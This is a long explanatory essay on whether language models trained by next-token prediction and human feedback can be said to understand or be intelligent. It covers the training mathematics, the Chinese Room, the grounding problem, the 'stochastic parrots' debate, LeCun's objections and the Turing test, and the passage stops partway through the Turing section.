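# Whether a text predictor tuned by human feedback can be called intelligent, and what that means for high-stakes decisions

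## How the systems are trained and what the question asks

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then tune the model on human judgements of its answers, and the result can hold a conversation, draft a contract or suggest a diagnosis. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. Computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether such a system understands what it writes, and whether it has general intelligence, meaning competence across many kinds of task. The disagreement matters in practice because hospitals, courts, government offices and armed forces already use these systems in high-stakes decisions, where an error can seriously harm someone's life, health, liberty, rights or livelihood.

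Much of the argument depends on how developers build the systems. Some people hold that a system built to continue text does only that, no matter how well. Others reply that continuing text well enough may require much more than knowing which words tend to follow which.

### Predicting the next token

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as P(token_i | token_1, …, token_i−1) and give the example "To be or not to", after which a trained model might assign the highest probability to "be". To produce an answer, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer sequence.

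The network is a very large set of adjustable numbers (weights) arranged in layers. Nearly all LLMs use a design called the transformer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates these lists by mixing in information from other tokens in proportion to their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this mixing lets the network connect "it" with "class" rather than "student".

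Training adjusts the weights so as to lower a penalty called the loss. For a single prediction the loss is

−ln p(correct token)

where "correct" means the token that in fact came next in the training text. If the network gave that token a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If it gave the token only 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Certainty in the correct token costs nothing, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. An optimisation procedure works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Since logarithms add, the losses over a whole passage sum to −ln of the probability that the model gives to the passage, so lowering the average loss amounts to making the training text more probable under the model.

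The formula compares the prediction with the text, not with the facts. Suppose a phrase continues one way in 80 of every 100 occurrences and another way in the remaining 20. A model that assigns these continuations probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50 on this phrase, while a model that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 0.93. A model minimizes its loss by matching the frequencies in the corpus, whether or not the common continuation is true. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) illustrates the resulting problem with a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want the model to represent the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers.

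The formula also doesn't specify how a network should reach its predictions. Recalling a passage, applying a grammatical pattern and doing a calculation can each raise the probability of the correct token, and the loss depends only on that probability. It is therefore hard to tell from the objective alone how a trained network makes a prediction, so researchers have looked inside the networks for representations of the world that the text describes.

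### From predictor to assistant

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, applies this loss to as much material as a developer can gather. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including software code, mathematical data and synthetic text. It also lists more than a billion images, so "text" describes the material only loosely. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a passage plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data.

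Turning a text predictor into an assistant takes further training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI made InstructGPT from its base model, GPT-3. The team hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, who wrote example answers to prompts. It then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with these answers, so that the model learned to continue a request with an answer.

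Then came reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a model towards answers that people rate highly. For a set of 33,000 prompts, the labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, and on such pairs the team trained a separate network, the reward model, to give any answer a score r. The scores connect to human choices through a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

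P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives a probability of 0.5 that a labeller will prefer either one. If A scores one point higher, the probability that a labeller prefers A is 0.73, and with a three-point lead it is 0.95. Training the reward model means lowering −ln σ(r_preferred − r_other), the same logarithmic penalty as before, applied to a comparison between answers instead of to a token. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a score of 2 alone does not show whether an answer is good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point by convention, at the average score of the labellers' own example answers.

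The reward model predicts which answers labellers will prefer, and labellers can approve of an answer that is wrong. The labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on 72% of the time, and those of labellers they had never seen about 70% of the time. A reward model therefore predicts a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

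In the last step the team tuned the language model itself, on 31,000 prompts without any human labels, so as to maximise

expected reward − β × D(tuned model ‖ starting model)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The starting model is the one already fine-tuned on example answers. D is the average, over answers the tuned model produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models agree, and the number β sets how strongly the tuned model is penalized for departing from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it was trained to score, and without the penalty the language model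 tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact solution, at least on paper. Under the best possible tuned model, the probability of an answer is proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × e^(r/β)

In an invented example, the starting model gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and the reward model scores B one point higher. With β = 5, the tuned model gives B with probability 0.45, only slightly more often than before. With β = 1 the probability of B rises to 0.64, and with β = 0.25 it rises to 0.97.

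One can read this solution as support for the view that tuning adds nothing of its own, since it only re-weights answers that the predictor could already have produced. Re-weighting can still turn a rare answer into the usual one. At β = 0.25, an answer that starts with a probability of one in a thousand and scores three points above every rival reaches a probability of 0.99. Tuning also had a large effect in InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the largest version's answers to those of the untuned GPT-3 85% of the time, and they even preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to the untuned one with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, the tuned models made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3.

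Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that fine-tuning and RLHF change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter over a neutral core. Many products also have separate filters.

### What the systems of 2026 add

The phrase "a model trained to predict text and tuned by human feedback" only partly describes the systems now in use, because their training involves more than those two steps.

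Developers now also apply reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a program can check, so the reward comes from the check rather than from a model of human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the usual algorithms accept any reward function, including one based on such checks. By contrast, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, which tunes a model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, works only with preference data. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards is no longer confined to the largest laboratories. *SPT* (2026) applied it to a small open model with 360 million weights, using a mixture of mathematics problems and instructions whose constraints a program can verify.

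This matters to the argument because a correct solution earns the reward even if no labeller would have liked it and nothing similar appears in the corpus. But the method requires a program that can check the answer. Programs can check many answers in mathematics and software, but nobody can write one that verifies whether a prison sentence was just or a treatment plan was wise. For many high-stakes questions, developers therefore still depend on human judgement of some kind.

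Models now also write out intermediate steps. OpenAI states in its system card for GPT-5.5, the document describing the model and its tests, that it uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. Each step becomes part of the text from which the network computes the next token, so the network runs many more times on a hard question than it would for a single-token answer, and later runs can use the results of earlier ones.

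The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a "harness", the code around the model that composes its input, runs the tools its output calls for, records the state of the task and feeds the results back in. The loop of reasoning, acting and observing can continue without a person guiding each step. Anthropic says its tests of Claude Opus 5 covered several such uses: searching for information, coordinating several agents and operating a computer.

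A harness can make a large difference. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to the databases of the American National Center for Biotechnology Information. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model in GeneGPT still worked by predicting one token at a time, but the combined system could do what the unaided models mostly could not.

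Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that an LLM only predicts tokens, and therefore cannot reason, because its pretraining minimises prediction error. The inference overlooks the later stages of training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Their point undermines one argument for scepticism, but it is not evidence that LLMs can reason, since a system could do more than predict tokens and still have learned nothing deep.

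### Competence and performance

That evidence comes mostly from tests. Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the observed result. Performance is imperfect evidence of competence, because a fluent speaker will garble sentences when exhausted, and a student who has already seen the exam will score above their true ability.

Test scores can overstate or understate an LLM's ability. A model may score well because the test items were in its training data, or because a superficial pattern correlates with the right answers. It may score badly because of something that has little to do with the ability being tested, such as an awkward format.

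In a good test, competing explanations predict different results. Millière and Buckner describe one from the study of grammar. Researchers give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. A model that tracks the subject of the sentence should give "are" the higher probability, while one that matches the verb to the nearest noun should give it to "is". Prompts like "The keys" can't distinguish these explanations, however many are tested, because both predict "are". Modern models do well on a wide range of harder cases like "The keys to the cabinet", which suggests that they are sensitive to sentence structure and not just to neighbouring words.

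Tests designed for people carry an extra risk when used on machines. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) cite a result that put GPT-4 in the top 10% on the American bar exam. Licensing bodies treat a law graduate's high score as a sign of legal understanding, which is reasonable because people who score well tend to have relevant experience and the ability to handle new cases. Chen and colleagues point out that the score may not mean the same for an LLM, which has no experience of legal practice and may lack the ability to generalise that the exam measures in humans. A client who trusts the system because of its exam score is relying on a correlation that nobody has established for machines.

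### Four accounts of understanding

Even if the tests were perfect and everyone agreed on what a system could do, people could still disagree about whether it understood anything, because they mean different things by "understand". A common starting point is that understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another, but accounts differ beyond that. Chen and colleagues, who come from psychology, philosophy and computer science, survey these accounts without endorsing any.

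They put the question in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is what it is supposed to understand. S needs specifying because it might be transformer-based LLMs in general, one trained model, that model with access to the internet, or the model and its human user together. This distinction matters with the tools of 2026, since a claim that holds for a model with a database attached may fail for the model alone. T also needs specifying, because a system might grasp English syntax but have a poor grasp of English irony.

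To compare the accounts, they imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a table of observed distances, and it gets 83% of the answers right on a certain test. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula d = ½gt², where t is the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. Because the formula ignores air friction, EQUATION gets only 76% right on the same test. (The percentages are invented for the example.) Two scientists agree on every fact about the systems but disagree about which one understands falling objects better. One holds that the score is at least part of what understanding is, and so chooses LOOK-UP. The other takes the score to be indirect evidence at best and prefers EQUATION, whose internal structure captures something about the process that generated the data.

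On the second scientist's model-based account, understanding depends on a system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. A prominent candidate is a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and guides the system's behaviour. EQUATION, unlike LOOK-UP, explicitly represents how distance depends on time, and on this account that difference determines which one understands, whatever their scores. It is hard to specify which internal properties are enough, and methods for detecting them in a large network work only under limited conditions. Another difficulty is that a system may contain the relevant structure without using it. Few people would say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if a scan found the law encoded in their brain but they misapplied it whenever it came up.

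That last case pushes people towards an ability-based account, on which understanding consists in what a system can do. The verdict then depends on which abilities count. LOOK-UP has the better test score, but if its table lists only whole seconds, it has no entry for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION returns 30.6 metres. Success on cases that differ from those already seen is called generalisation. EQUATION does better on an ability-based account that gives weight to generalisation, or to answering "what if things had been different?" questions, such as how far the object would fall on the Moon. It is difficult, though, to infer an ability from a finite set of observed successes. Somebody who has watched EQUATION do well on objects in a vacuum still has to decide whether to credit it with an understanding of falling objects in general or of something narrower. The inference is harder still when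 developers optimise a system for a particular benchmark (a standard test), because a good score on it then becomes weaker evidence of anything else.

Chen and colleagues treat the remaining two accounts as requirements that one may add to either of these. One concerns causal history. An image classifier's label "class 949" is tied to strawberries because the training images for that class were pictures of strawberries that people had labelled as such. An LLM that has processed only text is tied to strawberries indirectly, through writers who had seen and eaten them, and philosophers dispute whether an indirect tie is enough. The requirement gives a less clear result for the imaginary systems. If the entries in LOOK-UP record real objects dropped through real air, LOOK-UP has a direct connection to its target, although the target is narrow and hardly amounts to gravity. The example leaves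 the history of EQUATION open.

The other requirement is subjective experience. It seems most plausible for subjects such as grief or love, which someone may say a person cannot really understand without having felt them. It does not readily distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION, and there is no widely accepted measure of experience to apply to a machine. A weaker version holds that experience is only how people usually form an adequate internal model of grief. Understanding would then depend on having the model, and a system that acquired it another way would not be disqualified.

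These differences can affect practical decisions. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI psychiatrist that can prescribe medication for anxiety. Four experts might examine it: one decodes its internal representations, one runs benchmarks, one traces its training history, and one asks whether it could feel anything. They could reach four different verdicts on whether it understands anxiety, even if they agreed on every observation. More data would not resolve the disagreement, because each expert has a different view of what the data would need to show.

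### Intelligence, understanding, consciousness and reliability

Public argument about these systems tends to treat questions about intelligence, understanding, consciousness and reliability as one. General intelligence depends on how many kinds of task a system can handle, how well it handles them, and how readily it adapts to new ones, though people dispute how much of each the word "intelligent" requires. Understanding is specific to a subject, so a system may understand one subject but not another. A system is conscious if it has any experience at all. Reliability is how often a system gives the right result on a given kind of case, and how its errors are distributed.

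Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A dog is very probably conscious but cannot read a contract. A surgeon who understands an operation may be unreliable at the end of a double shift. On most of the accounts above, LOOK-UP has little claim to understand gravity, but an engineer who needs only the times listed in the table would do better to use it than EQUATION, by 83% to 76%. That engineer would be in difficulty if a job required a time missing from the table. This is one reason people who care only about reliability still take an interest in understanding, since it might help them predict what will happen in cases no one has tested.

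Consciousness is the least connected to the rest. Lin separates functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from experiential understanding, and credits current LLMs with a substantial amount of the first in bounded domains and none of the second. Not everyone accepts such a clean separation. Chen and colleagues report that earlier philosophers mostly dismissed the idea that understanding requires consciousness, while some recent ones argue that understanding depends on the ability to imagine, which they take to be a conscious experience. On that view, a conclusion about consciousness would also apply to understanding, but a hospital still couldn't use it to work out how many tumours the system misses.

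## The case that predicting text does not yield understanding

Decades before anyone built an LLM, philosophers were arguing that computers cannot understand language. Their best-known argument applies to every computer program. Later arguments concern systems that learn from text, and are more relevant to how developers train today's models.

### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued against "strong AI", his name for the view that a computer running the right program literally understands things. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by shape in the rulebook, copies out the ones it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside can't tell his answers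 from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the questions. A computer following the same rules would have nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

The usual answer, the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese, including the rulebook and the notes Searle makes as he works. On this view, Searle does the job of a processor, and nobody claims that a processor understands Chinese. Searle responded that he could memorise the rulebook, do the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system and still understand no Chinese.

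The man's denial that he understands Chinese is not decisive, though. If someone asks him in English whether he knows Chinese, he says no, but if someone asks in Chinese, the memorised rules produce a fluent yes. Anyone who trusts only the English answer is assuming that the rules could not produce any understanding apart from his own, which is the point in dispute. The systems reply shows that an intuition about the man can't settle whether the whole system understands Chinese, but it doesn't establish that the system does.

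Searle's argument would apply just as well to a program that simulated a brain neuron by neuron, so it has little to do with predicting tokens. Searle accepted this consequence because he thought understanding depends on the physical causal powers of brains. He also assumed the room's answers were perfect, so his argument gives no reason to expect worse medical advice from the room than from a Chinese doctor.

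### The grounding problem and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a narrower difficulty in 1990, known as the grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would find that each definition led only to more Chinese words, never to a thing in the world. Millière and Buckner explain that a model trained only on text seems to be in the same position. It can learn which tokens tend to follow which, but apparently nothing connects any of them to what they stand for.

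Harnad proposed tying some elementary words to things through the senses and building the rest from those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description. This makes grounding partly an engineering problem, whereas Searle held that no engineering would be enough unless it reproduced the brain's causal powers. Searle considered putting the room inside a robot with cameras, and replied that the camera signals would be more symbols for the person inside to manipulate. Many current models train on images as well as text, so they no longer fit Harnad's worst case, although it is disputed whether matching pictures with captions provides the right sort of connection.

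The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which the journalist Weil calls "the octopus paper". Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

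The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, the octopus can reply with vague praise, but it has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. When a bear then attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

The argument behind the story has four premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms (E) and something outside language, in the first place what speakers intend to communicate (I). In symbols, M ⊆ E × I, which is a set of pairs (e, i).
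2. To understand an expression e is to recover the intent i that goes with it.
3. The training data of a language model consist of forms only, so the model gets many examples of e and none of i.
4. No learner can work out a relation between two kinds of thing from examples of just one kind.

It follows that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it has.

The octopus story is now less convincing than the argument it illustrates. The octopus cannot help A because the islanders had never discussed bears, but an LLM's training text contains a great deal about bears and sticks, and a current chatbot can give A sensible advice. Bender and Koller can reply that giving sensible advice is not the same as understanding, but then the emergency adds no support to their case, which rests on the premises alone.

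The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because how people put words together depends partly on how the world is. Given a table of travel times between fifty towns, with the towns labelled only X1 to X50, a reader could draw a fairly good map but could not tell which country it showed. Similarly, a learner might recover much of the world's structure from text without being able to tell which things have that structure.

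In lecture slides about the 2020 paper, Bender also notes that babies need interaction to learn a language, and that television or radio alone is not enough. This is good evidence about babies but weaker evidence about other learners, particularly ones that process orders of magnitude more words than any child hears.

The third premise no longer describes most products. Bender and Koller limited their conclusion to training on form alone. In one of their examples, a model has to run a Java program after reading a vast number of them without seeing what any of them does. Developers now reward models for writing programs that pass tests, and tune them on people's rankings of answers, which carry some information about what the person asking wanted. Neither practice shows that the models have learned meaning, but Bender and Koller's argument doesn't rule that out, because it applies only to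 systems that have seen nothing but form.

### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), Bender's next paper, gave the sceptical case its slogan. Bender and her colleagues asked whether language models could be too big, and wrote mostly about the drawbacks of scale. They recommended that researchers weigh environmental impact and financial cost first, document their datasets instead of taking in everything on the web, and look for directions other than ever larger models. In her lecture slides, Bender (2025) lists the paper's further concerns that datasets overrepresent dominant viewpoints and that machine-made text can reproduce systems of oppression and mislead people.

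The claim about understanding takes up a short passage. "Stochastic" means random, according to some set of probabilities. In lectures, Bender (2024) uses an abbreviated definition of a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" linguistic forms from its training data "without any reference to meaning". According to the passage, the model's text also has no basis in an intent to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind.

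These denials should be considered separately. In *🎯🦜*, the artist and critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) went through the passage sentence by sentence and mostly defended it. He found the denial about the reader hardest to accept, because an industry now calibrates these systems to an imagined reader, through RLHF among other methods. On intent, he concedes that the training data are full of people sharing thoughts with a listener, but argues that the data preserve only the surface of this activity, not the intention behind it.

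He defends the claim that a text predictor has no world model, even when it can look up whether a train has left. The timetable reaches the model as more text, so he thinks looking it up makes the system more useful but doesn't change much about meaning. He may be conceding too little. Researchers can examine the inside of a network to investigate whether it contains a world model and uses it to produce text. The argument about intent is harder to test, since people disagree about what having an intention requires.

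The phrase soon spread separately from the paper. Bender and Mitchell both published updates on the metaphor in 2026, and Salvaggio often draws on Mitchell's in his own reading. Bender also gave an interview to *IEEE Spectrum* that June. According to a short summary in a news digest, AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, she said that the phrase was never a label for all AI, only for language models that generate synthetic text, that it was not an insult, and that the paper had been broader than the meme. The phrase and the paper have become so separate that an introduction to her in El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) credits the phrase to one study and the work with Gebru to another, although they are the same paper.

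Bender also objects when people apply the phrase "stochastic parrot" to humans. In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) calls this an appropriation of the term, and suggests that Altman wanted to defuse a description that undermined his company's claims by asserting that people do something similar. His remark does point to a gap in the sceptical case, because anyone who says that prediction is not understanding needs to explain what people do differently.

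Bender gives such an account in the same article. She says that readers use everything they know about a writer to infer what that person must have been trying to convey by choosing those words. They don't simply unpack a meaning the writer put into the text. Because they do this by reflex, they also do it with machine-made text and imagine a mind that isn't there. She told El Español (*Emily Bender, experta en IA*, 2026) that companies deliberately strengthen this illusion, for example by making chatbots write in the first person.

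If Bender is right that readers reflexively find meaning in text, then a chatbot's answers seeming meaningful is poor evidence that it understands them. But readers do this whether or not there is a mind behind the text, so the reflex can't show that there is none. To argue that, Bender relies on her view that the systems only manipulate form, which she supports with the octopus thought experiment.

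Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, say that even flawless execution of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system "intelligent". They recall a 1976 warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about programmers who name a routine UNDERSTAND. McDermott advised calling it G0034 and then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. His advice leaves room for a positive answer, so a sceptic who would accept no evidence is not following it.

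Salvaggio has become wary of the slogan "stochastic parrots". In *on flocks*, a published exchange with Bender, Salvaggio explains that anyone who uses it gets "a hundred AI bros" insisting that the systems don't work that way, and that other metaphors are available. The online essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* attributes the confusion to the lack of a clear definition, and argues that the critique is refuted on some interpretations but still valid on others.

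### Inheriting meaning from human writers

The travel-time map did not determine which places it represented. One school of philosophy holds that a speaker can refer to a thing without being able to identify it at all.

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this view, called externalism, in the 1970s. On Kripke's account, an initial "baptism" gives a name its bearer, and later speakers learn the name from earlier ones in a chain that leads back to the baptism. Someone who has overheard the name "Feynman" still refers to Feynman, even if they know only that he was a physicist or have mostly false beliefs about him. Millière and Buckner report that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) apply this view to LLMs. The training text contains names that already belong to such chains. If a model counts as part of the linguistic community, the words it generates could refer to things it has never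 encountered.

Kripke required that a speaker intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they got it from, and it is unclear that an LLM can intend anything. Koch argues that the design of LLMs can replace this intention, because developers build them to reproduce past patterns of use, which secures the continuity Kripke wanted. Pepp drops the requirement. She points to cases in which people refer involuntarily and to the competence of young children, and argues that mechanical repetition can pass reference on.

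Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare the models to cultural technologies rather than to speakers. On their view, which they call bibliotechnism, an LLM's output derives its meaning only from the human text behind it.

New names are a problem for the view that an LLM's words inherit all their meaning from earlier human use. An LLM can draw a picture out of typed characters and invent a name for one of its parts. No chain leads from that name back to an earlier act of naming, so if the name refers to anything, the model itself seems to have done the naming. Lederman and Mahowald respond that if attributing beliefs and intentions to an LLM gives the most tractable explanation of its behaviour, then it has them, including the intention to name something. This solves the puzzle but makes a large concession, since a theory that began by treating the model as something like a printing press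 now gives it a mind of sorts because of how it behaves. Pepp suggests a more modest basis, a primitive ability to have a particular object in mind, which a model might achieve by processing its input and what it has already generated.

If a chatbot's words inherit their reference from human usage, that would answer the objection that its sentences mean nothing, but it wouldn't show that the chatbot understands them. A photocopied newspaper refers to the president even though the photocopier understands nothing about politics. Reference also doesn't make the sentences reliable. A chatbot's answer can refer to the drug warfarin and still be false, and a patient who believes it can come to harm.

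Conceptual role semantics holds that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of other concepts and the inferences that connect them. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear object to refer to. Writing about justice contains evidence of how it bears on fairness, punishment and law, and Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model can learn these relations from text. This contradicts Bender and Koller's first premise. If meaning consists largely of relations among concepts, a learner with only text may have access to much of it.

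The theory that words get their meaning from their relations to other words had problems long before LLMs. If the whole network of relations fixes each meaning, a change anywhere in it could change every meaning, and two people with different beliefs about law could hardly mean the same thing by "justice". It is also hard to explain how relations among symbols determine when a sentence is true.

Another objection, which Millière and Buckner consider the most serious for LLMs, is that statistical correlations between words may only simulate the inferential roles the theory requires. Unlike a correlation, an inference can be right or wrong. Ned Block, who developed the theory, also required that the network connect sensory input with behaviour, and an LLM alone has neither in any straightforward sense. A model that runs in a harness and reads the results of its actions comes somewhat closer,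 though Salvaggio would say that it only receives more text.

Another obstacle, which Millière and Buckner discuss, is that a model's internal states may not have the function of tracking the world. A state that represents something must be able to misrepresent it, and on many theories this requires that the state have the function of tracking that thing. Training on next-token prediction seems to select for states that track text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training, particularly on human preferences, can give internal states the function of tracking the world. If so, tuning matters to the debate about meaning as well as to how the model behaves. Their argument is about what tuning can select for, so any particular model still needs checking.

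### What a training objective leaves open

Sceptics often skip this philosophy and conclude from the training objective alone that an LLM can't reason or understand. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, and it combines two separate mistakes.

One objection to calling language models parrots is that the label ignores everything that happens after pretraining. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), an article in the magazine The Argument, argues that the label was coined for models that had only learned to continue text and that today's models are nothing like them. But a sceptic can accept this and still say that the system predicts tokens, now in a way that pleases people.

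The deeper mistake is to treat the training objective as a complete description of the trained system. This would be a mistake even about a base model that nobody had tuned, because a model trained only to predict text may become able to translate between languages or solve mathematical problems. Bender's 2024 lecture slides come close to this mistake when they state that the only thing an LLM "learns" is which sequence of letters and punctuation is likely to come next. Training scores the model on that prediction, which leaves open what the network had to acquire to predict well.

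Some arguments from training avoid the redescription fallacy, however. Millière and Buckner acknowledge that the training data and objective plausibly constrain what a model can learn, and that mathematicians can prove limits on what a transformer can compute unless its design or the way it is run changes. Such arguments need a premise that connects the training to the limit. Bender and Koller's premise is that nobody can learn a relation from only one side of it. Piantadosi and Hill in effect reject that premise, but an argument that relies on it doesn't commit the redescription fallacy. The grounding problem also avoids the fallacy because it concerns what the data lack, as does Searle's argument because it doesn't mention training.

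Pointing out the fallacy also does not answer sceptics who argue from behaviour. The crudest version of their view is that LLMs replay stored text. In 1981, Block described such a machine, now known as Blockhead, which holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a huge database of possible exchanges. Evidence counts against LLMs working this way. They memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text that is absent from their training data, and their capacity to memorise is limited.

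A subtler sceptical argument is that LLMs interpolate, meaning that they succeed on cases that resemble their training examples and fail unpredictably on others. This would explain why a trivial change of wording can sometimes make them perform much worse. The same might be true of a system trained on any objective. Only experiments with unfamiliar cases can test the claim. Hospitals and courts should worry about it more than the other sceptical claims, because it implies that LLMs will make errors.

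Bender also argues in her encyclopedia article that claims about a model's abilities extrapolate from a finite set of test items, and are unsupported without a theory of how the system produces the right answers. Pointing out the redescription fallacy does not answer this argument either. Millière and Buckner, who disagree with her about a good deal, also want researchers to study the mechanisms inside trained models. But her standard is strict, since people credited one another with abilities long before anyone had a theory of the brain.

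### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, also thinks LLMs are a dead end on the way to human-like intelligence, but his reasons are unrelated to Searle's or Bender's. He accepts that a machine could understand, and expects machines to have a form of morality one day. But in a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, he argued that text is too poor a source of information, The Decoder reported.

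LeCun compared the data used to train LLMs with what a child takes in. An LLM might train on about 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has taken in far less text, but has received about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the largest LLMs train on. In the first months of life, a child learns that objects fall and that they continue to exist when out of sight. LeCun said that LLMs still struggle with basic physical tasks and that no robot can clear the dinner table.

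The reported figures don't quite agree. The Decoder gives the capacity of the optic nerve as 20 megabytes per second, and at that rate 10^14 bytes arrive in about 58 days. Four years of twelve-hour days would bring more than ten times as much, about 1.3 × 10^15 bytes. The larger total helps LeCun's argument if the issue is how much information text leaves out, but weakens it if the issue is efficiency, because the child then needs far more data than he allowed. Raw bytes are also a crude measure, since each moment of vision mostly repeats the one before, while a sentence may sum up years of observations.

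LeCun also has a technical reason for doubting that the method used for text will work for the physical world. A model can assign a probability to every token because the vocabulary is finite, but a video has too many possible next frames to list with a probability for each. LeCun said that attempts over twenty years to predict video pixel by pixel had failed. He favours designs such as JEPA, which learn an abstract description of a scene and predict how that description will change, leaving out details that nobody could foresee. Since JEPA also makes predictions, LeCun objects only to predicting tokens and pixels, not to prediction in general. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who shares his doubts about scaling, would combine neural networks with symbolic methods.

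Brown compared training with evolution. Natural selection follows a simple rule, leaving more offspring, yet it has produced creatures that do much else. Training a model to lower its prediction error could likewise produce abilities nobody specified. He cited models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data, and studies that found pathways for mathematics in networks nobody had programmed to do mathematics. He saw no sign that the gains from more data and computing power were running out.

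The comparison with evolution is a good reply to the argument that a simple objective produces a simple system, but LeCun does not make that argument. The Olympiad results show that a model can learn more than recall from text. However, people can write down almost everything about mathematics, which they cannot do for clearing a table. So Brown may be right about mathematics while LeCun is right about household chores. To rebut LeCun's argument about such chores, Brown would need a model that had learned mainly from text and could handle unfamiliar objects in an ordinary kitchen.

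## The case that what these systems can do is intelligence

Brown argued from what the models can do, not from how developers train them. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, proposed judging machines this way in 1950, when no machine could hold a conversation.

### Turing's game and the 2025 result

Turing considered the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing thought nobody would then have grounds for calling the human intelligent but not the machine.

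Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, points out that Turing compared a version of the imitation game without the human witness to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". How much it reveals depends on the examiner. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. A judge who only chats may accept a machine that an expert would catch, so Rapaport considers the Turing test to be many tests of the same general kind rather than a single test.

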